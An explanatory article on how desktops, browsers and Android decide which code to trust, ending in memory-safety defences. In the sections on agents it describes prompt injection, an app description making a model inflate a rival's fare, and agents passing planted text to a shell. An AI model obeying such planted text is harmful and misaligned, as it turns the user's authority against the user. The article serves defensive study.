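# How desktop, web and mobile platforms decide what code to trust, and what this gives AI agents

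## Principals, trust and the line between code and data

A computing platform is software that runs other programs, such as a desktop operating system like Windows or Linux, a web browser, or a phone system like Android. Some of those programs contain mistakes and some are malicious, so every platform needs rules about which code may run, whose rights it uses, and what it may read or change. It must also keep data, such as a document or a typed name, from being run as a command. Desktops, browsers and phones have different rules because they were developed at different times and for different users.

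Designers of AI agents now need such rules too. An agent is an AI model that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails and save a summary. The agent searches the mailbox, reads what it finds and writes a file.

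Much of the vocabulary for these rules dates from the 1970s, when one computer served many people at once.

### Whose rights a program uses

On a shared machine, many people's programs ran side by side, and the system had to identify whose program was requesting a file. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder used the word *principal* for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is therefore responsible for how they are used. The principal is the party whose rights a running program exercises.

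A principal was usually a person with an account, but not always. Someone in charge of valuable files might do everyday work under a second principal with no access to those files, so that a slip could not damage them. A principal might also stand for a committee and be usable only when all the members agreed. The designer chooses what counts as a principal, and the choice matters a great deal because two programs that run under the same principal have the same rights, and no rule about principals can keep them apart.

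On a classic Unix machine, a text editor runs under the account of the person who started it. When the editor asks to open a letter, the system checks whether that account may open it. The system would do the same for the person's tax records, which have nothing to do with the job. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone who is allowed in. Similarly, a Unix program opens a file by supplying its name, without presenting a credential.

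Ambient authority conflicts with *least privilege*, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. The editor needs access to one letter but has rights to everything its user owns. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a right.

### Checking every access

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but in 1972 a panel of specialists told it that no commercial system was suitable. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the designers of these systems had assumed a benign environment, in which any violation would be an accident. Teams that deliberately tried to break into such systems had succeeded in every case that the panel knew of.

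The panel proposed building systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Few systems of the time came close to meeting these requirements. The panel checked them against GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check switched off. So the system did not always invoke the monitor. Treating the supervisor as part of the monitor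 would not have solved the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement *complete mediation*, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of storing the results of earlier checks, because the rights may have changed since.

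The *trusted computing base* is the part of a real system that its security depends on, whether or not that part meets the panel's standard. *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined it as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The term is now usually used slightly more broadly, for every component that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. A component is "trusted" in the sense that the rule fails if the component fails, which is why the whole GCOS supervisor belonged to the trusted computing base. A larger base has more places where one mistake undoes the protection.

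### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still go wrong. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how a user of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, wiped out its billing records with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. This happened about eleven years earlier, and Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

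The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files licence", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX. A user who had learned the file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and let it overwrite the billing data with debugging output.

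Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because people have good reason to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want a file in it. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence.

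He attributed the problem to the compiler drawing its authority from both the user who ran it and the licence. It was meant to use the licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file had no way to specify which authority to use. A *confused deputy* is a program with its own authority that is led to use it on behalf of somebody who lacks that authority.

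Complete mediation did not help Tymshare, because the operating system checked the request and correctly allowed it under its rules. Least privilege would have helped only partly. If the compiler's licence had covered only STAT, it could not have overwritten the bills, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and overwritten the statistics.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to state which of its two authorities it was using. Under the user's hat, the request for BILL would have failed. But some programs needed more than two hats, and authority over things other than files needed separate mechanisms. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The user gives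 the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler has a separate one for STAT. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it and so can't pass one to the compiler.

Mainstream systems did not adopt this design. Miller and colleagues noted that the ordinary file permissions of Unix and Windows NT keep a file's name separate from the right to use it and leave that right ambient. Hardy's accident could therefore still happen on the machines most people went on to use.

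### Code and data

Nearly every computer is a stored-program computer, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers. The same number can be part of a photograph or an instruction, depending on whether the processor displays it or fetches it to execute. Compilers rely on this, because they produce output that can then run as a program. It also means that the *code-data boundary*, the line between what a system executes as instructions and what it only stores or processes, exists only where someone has defined and enforced it.

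A system can draw the line between code and data in memory itself. The access rules of Anderson's panel already had separate entries for data (READ and WRITE) and programs (EXECUTE). Modern processors have a no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory so that the processor won't run anything in it. Christodorescu and colleagues use this bit as their model of a dependable rule because it gives the same result every time.

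Code and data are harder to separate in text, because many languages put commands and values into one string and separate them only by punctuation. Suppose a program prints files by joining the word "print" to whatever name the user types, then passes the result to a command interpreter in which a semicolon ends one command and begins another. The name "report" works as intended, but "report; delete notes" yields two commands, and the interpreter runs both. By then there is just one string, and nothing in it marks the second half as a stranger's input. An attack in which input supplied as data ends up as instructions is called an *injection*.

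Browsers separate code from data by content type. In *The Web Origin Concept*, Barth (2011) explains that an image carries no authority, while a web page and the scripts in it can access everything that belongs to the site they came from. The browser identifies the type from a label that the server sends. Servers sometimes send the wrong label, so some browsers guess the type from the content, and a wrong guess can give a supposed image the powers of a web page.

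Injection and the confused deputy are separate failures, though they often occur together. At Tymshare, BILL was a file name throughout, so no data was run as code. In both failures, the harm depends on the rights of the misused program. An injected command runs with the authority of whatever principal the program was already acting for.

### Three starting points

The classic desktop, the browser and the phone began with different principals, and most of their other differences follow from that.

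| Platform | Principal | Trusted by default | Where untrusted code comes from | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic desktop | The user account | The operating system, and every program the user starts | Other users of a shared machine; later, software from the internet | The file's owner or an administrator |
| Web browser | The origin (roughly, the site) | The browser, and each page's scripts within their own origin | Any page the user opens | The browser's fixed rules, and origins that choose to share |
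| Android phone | The app | The operating system, and each app for its own data | App stores and other sources | User, developer and platform together; any one can refuse |

The desktop security model came from shared machines running software that their owners had chosen. It was meant to guard against outsiders and other users, and separate accounts protected users from each other. Trojan horses, programs that harm the person who runs them, were a known danger, but accounts offered no defence against them. Personal computers inherited this model, then began running software from many sources. Accounts do little there to stop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Android Platform Security Model* that ransomware need not break any rule of the operating system, because the user's account is allowed to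 rewrite the user's files.

Browsers could never assume that the user had chosen the software they run, because following a link means running code from a party the user may never have heard of, next to a page from the user's bank. The browser therefore treats each *origin*, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in a web address, as a principal. Under the same-origin policy, it keeps code from one origin away from another origin's data. Barth acknowledges that this design developed piecemeal and that the size of the unit is partly a historical accident. At many universities, all the students' pages are on one host and so share an origin, which means the browser doesn't protect them from one another.

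Phones came last, and their designers could draw on both earlier models. A phone is easy to lose, joins networks its owner knows nothing about, and collects more private data than most other devices. It also runs apps from many developers. Android therefore makes each app a principal with its own user ID, and does not treat an app as fully authorised to act for the user. To send a picture from one app to another, the user picks the receiving app, the first app offers the picture, the second accepts it, and the platform ensures that nothing else is shared. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who wrote from inside Google, admit that this appears to give users less power than a desktop does. In return, nobody can trick a user into giving one app access to another's data. The same authors also concede that the platform enforces everyone's consent while being one of the parties whose consent is required.

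### Where agents fit

An agent that reads email and writes files is much like Hardy's compiler. It acts with its user's authority while taking in text from people who don't have that authority. If the natural principal is the user, as on the classic desktop, then any message in the mailbox could let its sender exploit the user's rights.

The boundary between code and data is less clear for AI agents than on any of the older platforms. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of language. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker can plant text that the model follows as though its user had written it. A designer cannot simply forbid the model to act on what it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, a tool's documentation is also outside text, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool.

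The model also becomes part of the trusted computing base whenever a security rule depends on its judgement. A no-execute bit blocks every attempt to run code from the memory it marks, but if a model refuses correctly 99 times in 100, an attacker can keep trying to find the case it gets wrong.

Add-on apps for chatbots had already brought back a problem from early platforms, which ran programs with too little isolation between them. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) found that these chatbot systems loaded the descriptions of several third-party apps into one shared memory. In one of its examples, a ride-hailing app's description tells the model to inflate a rival's fare whenever the user asks for a comparison. The rival's app is not at fault, and the user sees only the two prices.

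## Deciding which programs may run: signatures, stores and developer checks

On a classic desktop, a program has all the rights of the person who starts it, so the decision to let it run matters a great deal. No platform can reliably tell from a program's code whether it will do harm, but most now use code signing to check where the program came from and whether anyone altered it on the way.

### How a signature works

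Suppose a company wants to offer a photo editor for download. Its signing tool first computes a *hash* of the program, a short, fixed-length number that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The tool then signs the hash with the company's *private key*, a number the company keeps secret. It signs the hash because signing a large file directly would be slow, according to CASC (2016), an association of certificate authorities. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature, but only the private key can produce one.

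The user's computer also needs to know whose public key it has. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks identities, issues a signed certificate that ties the key to the company's name. A second authority may vouch for the first, and the chain ends at a root certificate already stored on the user's machine. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) calls these stored certificates trust anchors and notes that their trustworthiness depends on how they are installed, stored and managed.

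To check the program, the operating system computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. It then follows the certificates up to a root it trusts and confirms that their dates are valid, as Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, describes. It may also check whether an authority has revoked any of them, for instance after a theft. Android checks the signature when it installs an app, and macOS does so when the user first opens a downloaded program. iOS keeps checking as it loads the code into memory.

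A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the program and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the program is harmless, because an attacker can sign malware with their own key or a stolen one. Cooper and colleagues list key theft and the signing of malicious code among the main threats to code signing.

SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, learned in 2020 that intruders had got into the process that built its updates. According to Thales, which sells signing products, the intruders added malware before the signing step, so the infected updates were signed with the company's own production key. Customers' computers that checked the update correctly found its signature valid. Thales also lists Adobe, ASUS and Bit9 as victims of attacks on code signing.

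### Desktops

Windows has long run ordinary programs that have no signature. Its main check depends on where a file came from. When a browser saves a download, it attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, showing that the file came from the internet. If the user opens a labelled program, a Microsoft service called SmartScreen looks up the reputation of the file and its publisher, and warns the user if the program is unknown. The user can still run it by clicking "More info" and then "Run anyway". A program can also run without this check if its label is lost, as happens with some tools for unpacking archives.

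Smart App Control, a stricter feature of Windows 11, lets a program run only if Microsoft's cloud service predicts that it is safe or, when the service can't make a prediction, if the program has a valid signature. Users can't exempt individual programs, so anyone who needs a blocked one has to turn the whole feature off.

In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it would move towards requiring signatures by default. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes Windows Baseline Security Mode, which will let only "properly signed" apps, services and drivers run, though users and administrators can make exceptions for particular apps. Microsoft also promised phone-style prompts when an app tries to access files or the camera. It gave no dates and did not define "properly signed". The definition matters because a signature from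 any recognised publisher is much easier to get than one that depends on a review by Microsoft.

Apple already requires more than a signature. *Gatekeeper*, a part of macOS, checks software from outside Apple's App Store when the user first opens it. By default, according to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the developer must have signed the app with a certificate from Apple, and Apple must have *notarized* it. This means that someone sent Apple a copy, and Apple scanned it and found no known malware. Apple then issues a ticket, which it keeps on its servers and which anyone can attach to the app without invalidating the signature. A distributor can therefore have an app notarized without the developer's key.

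Gatekeeper also asks the user to approve downloaded software before it opens for the first time. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains that someone may have tricked the user into running a program that looks like a data file. The user then has to enforce the separation between code and data, as a no-execute bit does in memory.

Macs with Apple's own processors have run only signed code since November 2020, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What’s happening with code signing and future macOS?* (2026). But the signature doesn't have to identify the program's author. A developer's tools can add an anonymous signature, which still reveals any later changes to the program.

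Notarization can also miss fraudulent apps, because Apple scans for known malware and a fraudulent app may contain none. The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization*, a series of articles for Mac users, warned in April 2026 that fraudulent apps are commonly notarized and that some had come from the App Store.

Users can override Gatekeeper, though Apple has made this harder. They could once Control-click (or right-click) a blocked app and choose "open". 9to5Mac described malware authors' fake installers, for copies of real apps with malware added, that told people to do this. Apple removed the shortcut in 2024, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024). Users must now find an "Open Anyway" button in the system settings, where it stays for about an hour. Apple's *Open an app by overriding security settings* calls such overrides the most common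 way that Macs get infected. Users can also turn Gatekeeper off altogether.

On Linux, most software comes from a repository run by the distribution, the group that assembles the operating system. Debian, for example, signs an index that leads to the hash of every package. The user's machine verifies the signature with keys that came with the system, then checks each download against its hash. The distribution vouches for the program, so the user's machine doesn't need a signature from the original developer. An administrator can add another repository and its key, or install a package file from anywhere. Ordinary users can generally run any program in their own directories without a check at launch.

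This arrangement depends on the people who supply the distribution's software. In early 2024, test versions of Debian and Fedora carried a backdoor in xz, a compression tool. The attacker had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer and was by then publishing its releases. The distributions built and signed their packages without knowing about the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slow.

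### Phones

Six Colors (2026), a publication about Apple, contrasts the open Mac with the company's other platforms, where developer membership, signing, scanning and App Store approval all restrict what can run. An iPhone will not run an app unless its signature leads back to Apple, and users cannot override this with an "Open Anyway" button as they can on a Mac. Apple's staff review each app before it enters the store. Developers can put test versions on registered phones, and companies can distribute internal apps to employees, but both need certificates from Apple.

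The EU's Digital Markets Act made Apple allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU from March 2024, and some developers can now also offer apps from their own websites. Apple still decides which apps can run. It notarizes these apps, using automated checks and a human review narrower than the App Store's, and iPhones still require a signature that Apple recognises.

Developers sign Android apps with keys they generate themselves, and no certificate authority has to confirm who they are. As Mayrhofer and colleagues explain, the phone implicitly trusts the key when the user first installs an app. It then accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key or, since Android 9, with a new key authorized using the old one. This links updates to whoever signed the first version without identifying that signer. If an attacker swaps the app before the first installation, the phone trusts the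 attacker's key, a case the paper treats as outside the platform's security model.

Openness was one of the five rules in that model. Developers could use any store or none and did not need central vetting. Google checked the identities of developers on its own store, Google Play, and its Play Protect scanner might examine apps from elsewhere, as SC Media notes. But someone could write an app and give it to a friend without dealing with Google.

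### Android's developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that every app on certified Android devices, the ones that ship with Google's services, would have to come from a verified developer. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is and does not review the app. Developers have to identify themselves, register their apps' identifiers and show that they hold the signing keys. This gives Google much the same role for Android that a certificate authority has elsewhere.

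The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had first planned to cover every app installed in those countries, but it limited the first phase to seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). The worldwide rollout will start with the same seven stores in January 2027. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will reach all other sources over several months. By Google's count, registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs.

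Users can still install an unregistered app by a slower route. Forsythe, who is responsible for app safety on Android, set out the steps in March:

1. The user turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching them.
2. They restart the phone and unlock it again, which cuts off a scammer who is on the line or watching the screen remotely.
3. They wait one day, so that a scammer can't rely on panic, and then confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
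4. They allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, and still see a warning when they install one.

People who install apps with adb, a developers' tool, do not have to wait (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Students and hobbyists can avoid the fee and the identity check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

Google argues that anonymity lets criminals return with a new app as soon as Google removes the last one. As its main evidence, it compares malware on Google Play with malware from *sideloading* (installing apps from outside a store). Frey reported over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than on Play, and by March 2026 Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times. Both numbers come from Google's own analysis, and neither post explains how Google counted, so the increase is hard to interpret.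 Play has malware too. From June 2024 to May 2025, the security company Zscaler found 239 malicious apps there, with 42 million downloads in total.

Sideloading is probably much riskier, but the ratio doesn't show that identity checks would help, because Google also reviews and scans the apps on Play. Frey wrote that identity checks on Play, which began in 2023, had helped stop bad actors, but she gave no figures. The first phase can't show whether the checks help either, because it started with seven established stores, while the problem, according to Google's figures, is sideloaded apps.

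EFF, a digital rights group, asks why Google needs to see a developer's driving licence to judge whether an app is safe. It worries more that governments could press Google to use the new registration system to block apps they dislike, or demand the names of developers who write tools for evading surveillance. EFF points out that Apple removed an app called ICEBlock at least partly because of threats from the US government, and that Google quickly did the same. It also suspects that registration will help Google protect its store from competitors.

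F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, objects that it can't make its developers register with Google and can't register the apps itself without taking over their identifiers, according to Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid*. More than 40 organisations, including Proton and the Tor Project, have asked Google to reverse the registration policy. In their letter, which TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse new 'alien security* covered in February 2026, they argue that Google is extending its control to distribution channels in which it has no legitimate role.

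Users can still install apps from unregistered developers through the slower route or adb, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the change when it claims that Google will block all such apps. Its stronger point is that Google delivers the slower route through Google Play Services, which Google can update by itself. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the route without releasing a new version of Android.

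The published rule that developers need no central vetting may still technically hold, because Mayrhofer and colleagues count only Android's open-source code as the platform, and the new check runs in a separate Google service. But on certified phones where the check applies, developers must register with Google if they want their apps to install through the normal process.

### The web

A browser faces a different problem because it downloads a web page's code when someone visits, usually without an installation. It relies on the encrypted connection. The site's server presents a certificate that ties a public key to a domain name, such as a bank's. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key. Encryption then prevents anyone on the network from altering the page unnoticed.

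The browser can therefore verify which origin sent the code, but the program itself is not signed. A site can change its code at any time, or send different code to one visitor, and the browser will run it under the same origin. This also lets a site fix a faulty program for everyone at their next visit. Fraudulent sites can also get valid certificates for their own domain names.

Many pages also load scripts from other companies' servers, and those scripts run with the full authority of the page. With *Subresource Integrity*, the page's author puts a script's expected hash in the tag that loads it, and the browser refuses to run the script if its hash differs. The script needs no separate signature because the expected hash came with the page over the encrypted connection. An attacker who can alter the page can also alter the hash.

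Checking a file against a fixed hash only suits files that stay the same. The domain polyfill.io supplied many websites with a script that helped older browsers run modern pages. In 2024, after a change of owner, it began to send malicious code. A fixed hash would not have been a practical defence, because the service normally sent different code to different browsers.

### Getting users to run the code

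Attackers can avoid many of these checks by persuading the user to run a malicious command. In a scheme called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to copy a command and run it. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* explains that the command downloads malware without passing through the browser's usual checks. Attackers first used ClickFix on Windows and later adapted it for Macs.

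Code signing does little to stop attacks that trick people into pasting malicious commands. The program that runs the command, PowerShell on Windows or Terminal on a Mac, has a valid signature, and the operating system treats the pasted text as the user's own instruction. Apple has responded by checking what people paste. Its *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes a warning shown to people who rarely use Terminal when they paste a command copied from a website, a message or a chat agent. They can still click "Paste Anyway", but macOS blocks the command if it recognises malware in it.

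An AI agent that can run commands doesn't need a person to paste them. It can pass text from a web page or a malicious *skill* (a package of instructions written for agents) directly to a validly signed command interpreter.

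## Keeping input from running as machine code

A signed program can still contain mistakes that let an attacker take it over while it runs. The best-known mistake of this kind is the *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, used one to break into machines.

### How a long name takes over a program

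Suppose a program written in the language C asks for a name and reserves a *buffer*, a fixed block of memory, of 16 bytes for it. The buffer is on the *stack*, where a program keeps the working data of each function it is running. The stack also holds the *return address*, which tells the processor where in the code to continue when the function ends. On a 64-bit machine the layout might look like this:

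| Bytes, counted from the start of the buffer | Intended contents | Contents after a 32-byte input |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | The name | Input bytes 0–15 |
| 16–23 | A saved value that the calling function needs | Input bytes 16–23 |
| 24–31 | The return address | Input bytes 24–31 |

C does not check whether the input fits in the buffer unless the programmer writes code to do so. Without that check, a 32-byte name fills the 16-byte buffer and overwrites the next 16 bytes. When the function ends, the processor reads bytes 24 to 31 of the name as an address and jumps there.

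A long name typed by accident usually just crashes the program, because its last bytes don't form a usable address. In the classic attack, the attacker puts machine instructions in the input and chooses those bytes so that the new return address points to them. The program then runs these instructions with all its own permissions.

Related mistakes occur on the *heap*, the region for data that outlives a single function. In a *use-after-free*, a program returns a block of memory to the system but keeps using its address, even though the block may now hold something else. Overflows and use-after-frees are both *memory-safety flaws*. Privacy Guides' *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found* (2026) repeats a common estimate that such flaws make up around 70% of all vulnerabilities.

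### Non-executable memory and code reuse

The classic attack needs the processor to run instructions from the stack, where a program normally keeps only data. The operating system prevents this with *non-executable memory*, by setting the no-execute bit on the stack and the heap.

The strictest form of the rule allows no memory to be both writable and executable. Apple applies it to the firmware of the small helper processors in its devices. At startup, the device loads the firmware into a protected region, then blocks writing inside that region and execution outside it.

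Non-executable memory reliably stops injected instructions from running, but the attacker still controls the return address and can point it at code already in the program. Early attacks jumped to a standard library function that starts other programs. A later technique, return-oriented programming, uses short fragments of existing code that each end with a return instruction. The attacker overwrites the stack with a list of the fragments' addresses. Each fragment does a small piece of work, and its return instruction sends the processor to the next address on the list.

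With enough fragments, an attacker can carry out almost any computation without adding any instructions. Code signing doesn't detect this either, because every instruction that runs belongs to the signed program or its libraries. The processor still handles the input as data, but the order of the addresses in it determines what the program does.

### Random addresses and canaries

To reuse code, an attacker must know where it is. *Address randomisation* puts the stack, the heap and the libraries at unpredictable positions, so an address that worked on one machine will probably crash the program on another. But on some 32-bit systems a library had only 65,536 possible positions, few enough for an attacker to try them all against a server that restarted after each crash. A second flaw may also reveal an address. A library usually moves as one block, so one leaked address is enough to work out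 the others in that library.

A *stack canary* protects the return address. The compiler adds code that places a random number between the buffer and the return address, then checks the number before the function returns. An overflow that runs from the buffer to the return address changes the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) lists StackGuard as an early and influential defence of this kind. Canaries don't protect the heap, and they miss a flaw that lets the attacker skip over the canary and write directly to a chosen address. An attacker who has read the canary can also write the same number back during an overflow.

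Address randomisation and canaries are *probabilistic* defences, which work only while the attacker can't guess or learn a secret. A *structural* defence, such as non-executable memory, blocks a step of the attack regardless of what the attacker knows, but it may block only that step. None of the three defences stops the program from trying to write 32 bytes into a 16-byte buffer.

### Control-flow integrity

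*Control-flow integrity* restricts where a program may jump. Before the program calls a function through an address held in memory, added code checks that the compiler marked the address as a valid destination. To check returns, many systems use a *shadow stack*, a protected second copy of the return addresses. If the two copies differ, the program stops.

Apple's processors have had a related defence, *pointer authentication*, since 2018. The processor uses a secret key to add a short signature to an address, and checks the signature before using the address. An attacker who overwrites the address would also have to forge the signature.

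These checks make code reuse much harder, but an attacker can still make the program call a function at the wrong moment if that function is on the list of valid destinations. A *data-only attack* changes the program's data without redirecting the program. For example, if an attacker can change a value that records whether someone is an administrator, the program will follow its normal path and grant the wrong person access.

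### Memory tagging

*Memory tagging* checks a program's reads and writes of data, which control-flow integrity does not check. The system gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and puts the same tag in the *pointer*, the address the program uses to reach the block. The processor compares the two tags at every access and raises an error if they differ. Tags are typically four to eight bits long, according to *LIPPEN* (2026), a paper on protecting pointers.

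Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the version of memory tagging introduced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Neighbouring blocks of memory always get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, which stops a program from reaching the block through an old pointer. Because the checks take time, Apple first separates different types of data into different areas of memory, and uses tags only for the smaller blocks within an area. The protection covers the *kernel* (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes.

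Tagging doesn't stop an overflow that stays inside one block, for example from a name into the next field of the same record, because the tag still matches. A four-bit tag also has only 16 possible values, so a random guess succeeds about one time in 16, although a wrong guess crashes the app and leaves a record. Attackers may also be able to learn a tag from tiny differences in timing, as researchers have shown on Google's Pixel phones. Apple designed its chips so that tags do not affect timing this way.

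Apple's own attack team spent five years testing the design. It tried to rebuild real attacks from the past, including six that Apple shows in a chart, but none of them worked, even when the team replaced the original flaws with new ones.

In May 2026 the security research company Calif reported the first public attack on the kernel of a Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement. The data-only attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A researcher found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working attack by 1 May. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the attack, but Calif wrote that getting past the new protection took human expertise. Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

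In October the same company took over an iPhone 18 Pro on stage in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that the attack survived a restart, which nobody had shown on Apple's current hardware since iOS 9. The researchers had to escape the app's sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat pointer authentication, again with help from AI models. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that they also got past Memory Integrity Enforcement and that Apple responded with an iOS update.

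The protection still stops some working tools. ElcomSoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, admits in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction program works on older Apple chips but fails on the A19 and M5, the first chips with the new protection.

Calif wrote that the system "was never meant to be hacker-proof". Apple's stated aim was to make attacks far more expensive, but AI is now making flaws easier to find. Apple fixed 273 flaws of all kinds in its September 2026 updates, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) links that number to AI-assisted discovery. A defence that depends on attackers running short of suitable flaws will probably weaken as more are found.

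### Memory-safe languages

*Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) notes that address randomisation, control-flow integrity and canaries each counter particular attacks but don't make C memory-safe. A *memory-safe language* prevents the original mistake. In Rust, the program checks each position in a buffer before using it, so the 32-byte name causes an error before anything gets overwritten. The compiler prevents use-after-frees by rejecting any program in which a reference could outlive its data. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that the compiler's check has no overhead when the program runs, while the buffer checks take a little time.

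Programmers sometimes need to control hardware or call older C code, which Rust's compiler can't verify. They mark such code "unsafe", and it can contain the same mistakes as C code. Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors either. A Rust program can still give the wrong person access, or pass a stranger's text to a command interpreter.

Android provides the best measurements of what changing programming language achieves. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in the six years to 2024, according to Google figures in The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Vander Stoep (2025), writing for Google in *Rust in Android*, reported that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of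 flaw became more common.

Google achieved this by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving much of the old code in place, where flaws become rarer as people find and fix them. By 2025, Google's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, counting lines added minus lines removed.

Vander Stoep also reported that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single flaw and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if Google has missed 99 of every 100 flaws in its Rust code, the rate would be only 20 per million lines.

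The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attack anyway, because it had placed inaccessible *guard pages* around the block of memory. An overflow would have hit one and crashed the program.

About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked unsafe, and Vander Stoep argues that even this part has fewer flaws per line than C or C++. He also found that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This matters for adoption because most of the other defences reduce speed or require extra effort.

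### Phones, desktops and browsers

Apple could introduce memory tagging quickly because it designs the iPhone's processor, operating system and developer tools. But older iPhones lack the hardware for it, and developers have to turn it on for their own apps.

Google has less control over Android phones because many companies make them. It can require a protection in Android's compatibility rules, and a device that fails the compatibility tests does not count as Android, according to Mayrhofer and colleagues. But in late 2025 Google was still working to require the allocator that protected against the CrabbyAVIF flaw, and it offered memory tagging only to users who joined a programme for people at high risk. Android apps can also be written in any language, so Google can't rely on a compiler to check them and has to enforce its protections while the apps run.

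Windows has to run programs that are decades old, some of which break under newer rules. It applies non-executable memory to every 64-bit program, but on ordinary PCs it protects only its own components and programs that opt in among 32-bit programs by default. It can't move an old program to a random address unless the developer built the program to be movable. Apple, by contrast, makes the chips in its Macs. It had not said whether Macs would get memory tagging when The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* appeared in September 2025, but the M5 chip soon added it.

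Browsers need an exception to non-executable memory, the oldest of these defences. To run pages quickly, a browser compiles JavaScript, the language of web pages, into machine code while the page is open, so it has to write new code into memory and then execute it. Browsers reduce the danger by making this memory writable only while the compiler is writing to it, and executable only afterwards. Apple's iOS allows browser engines to compile code this way but normally forbids other apps to do so.

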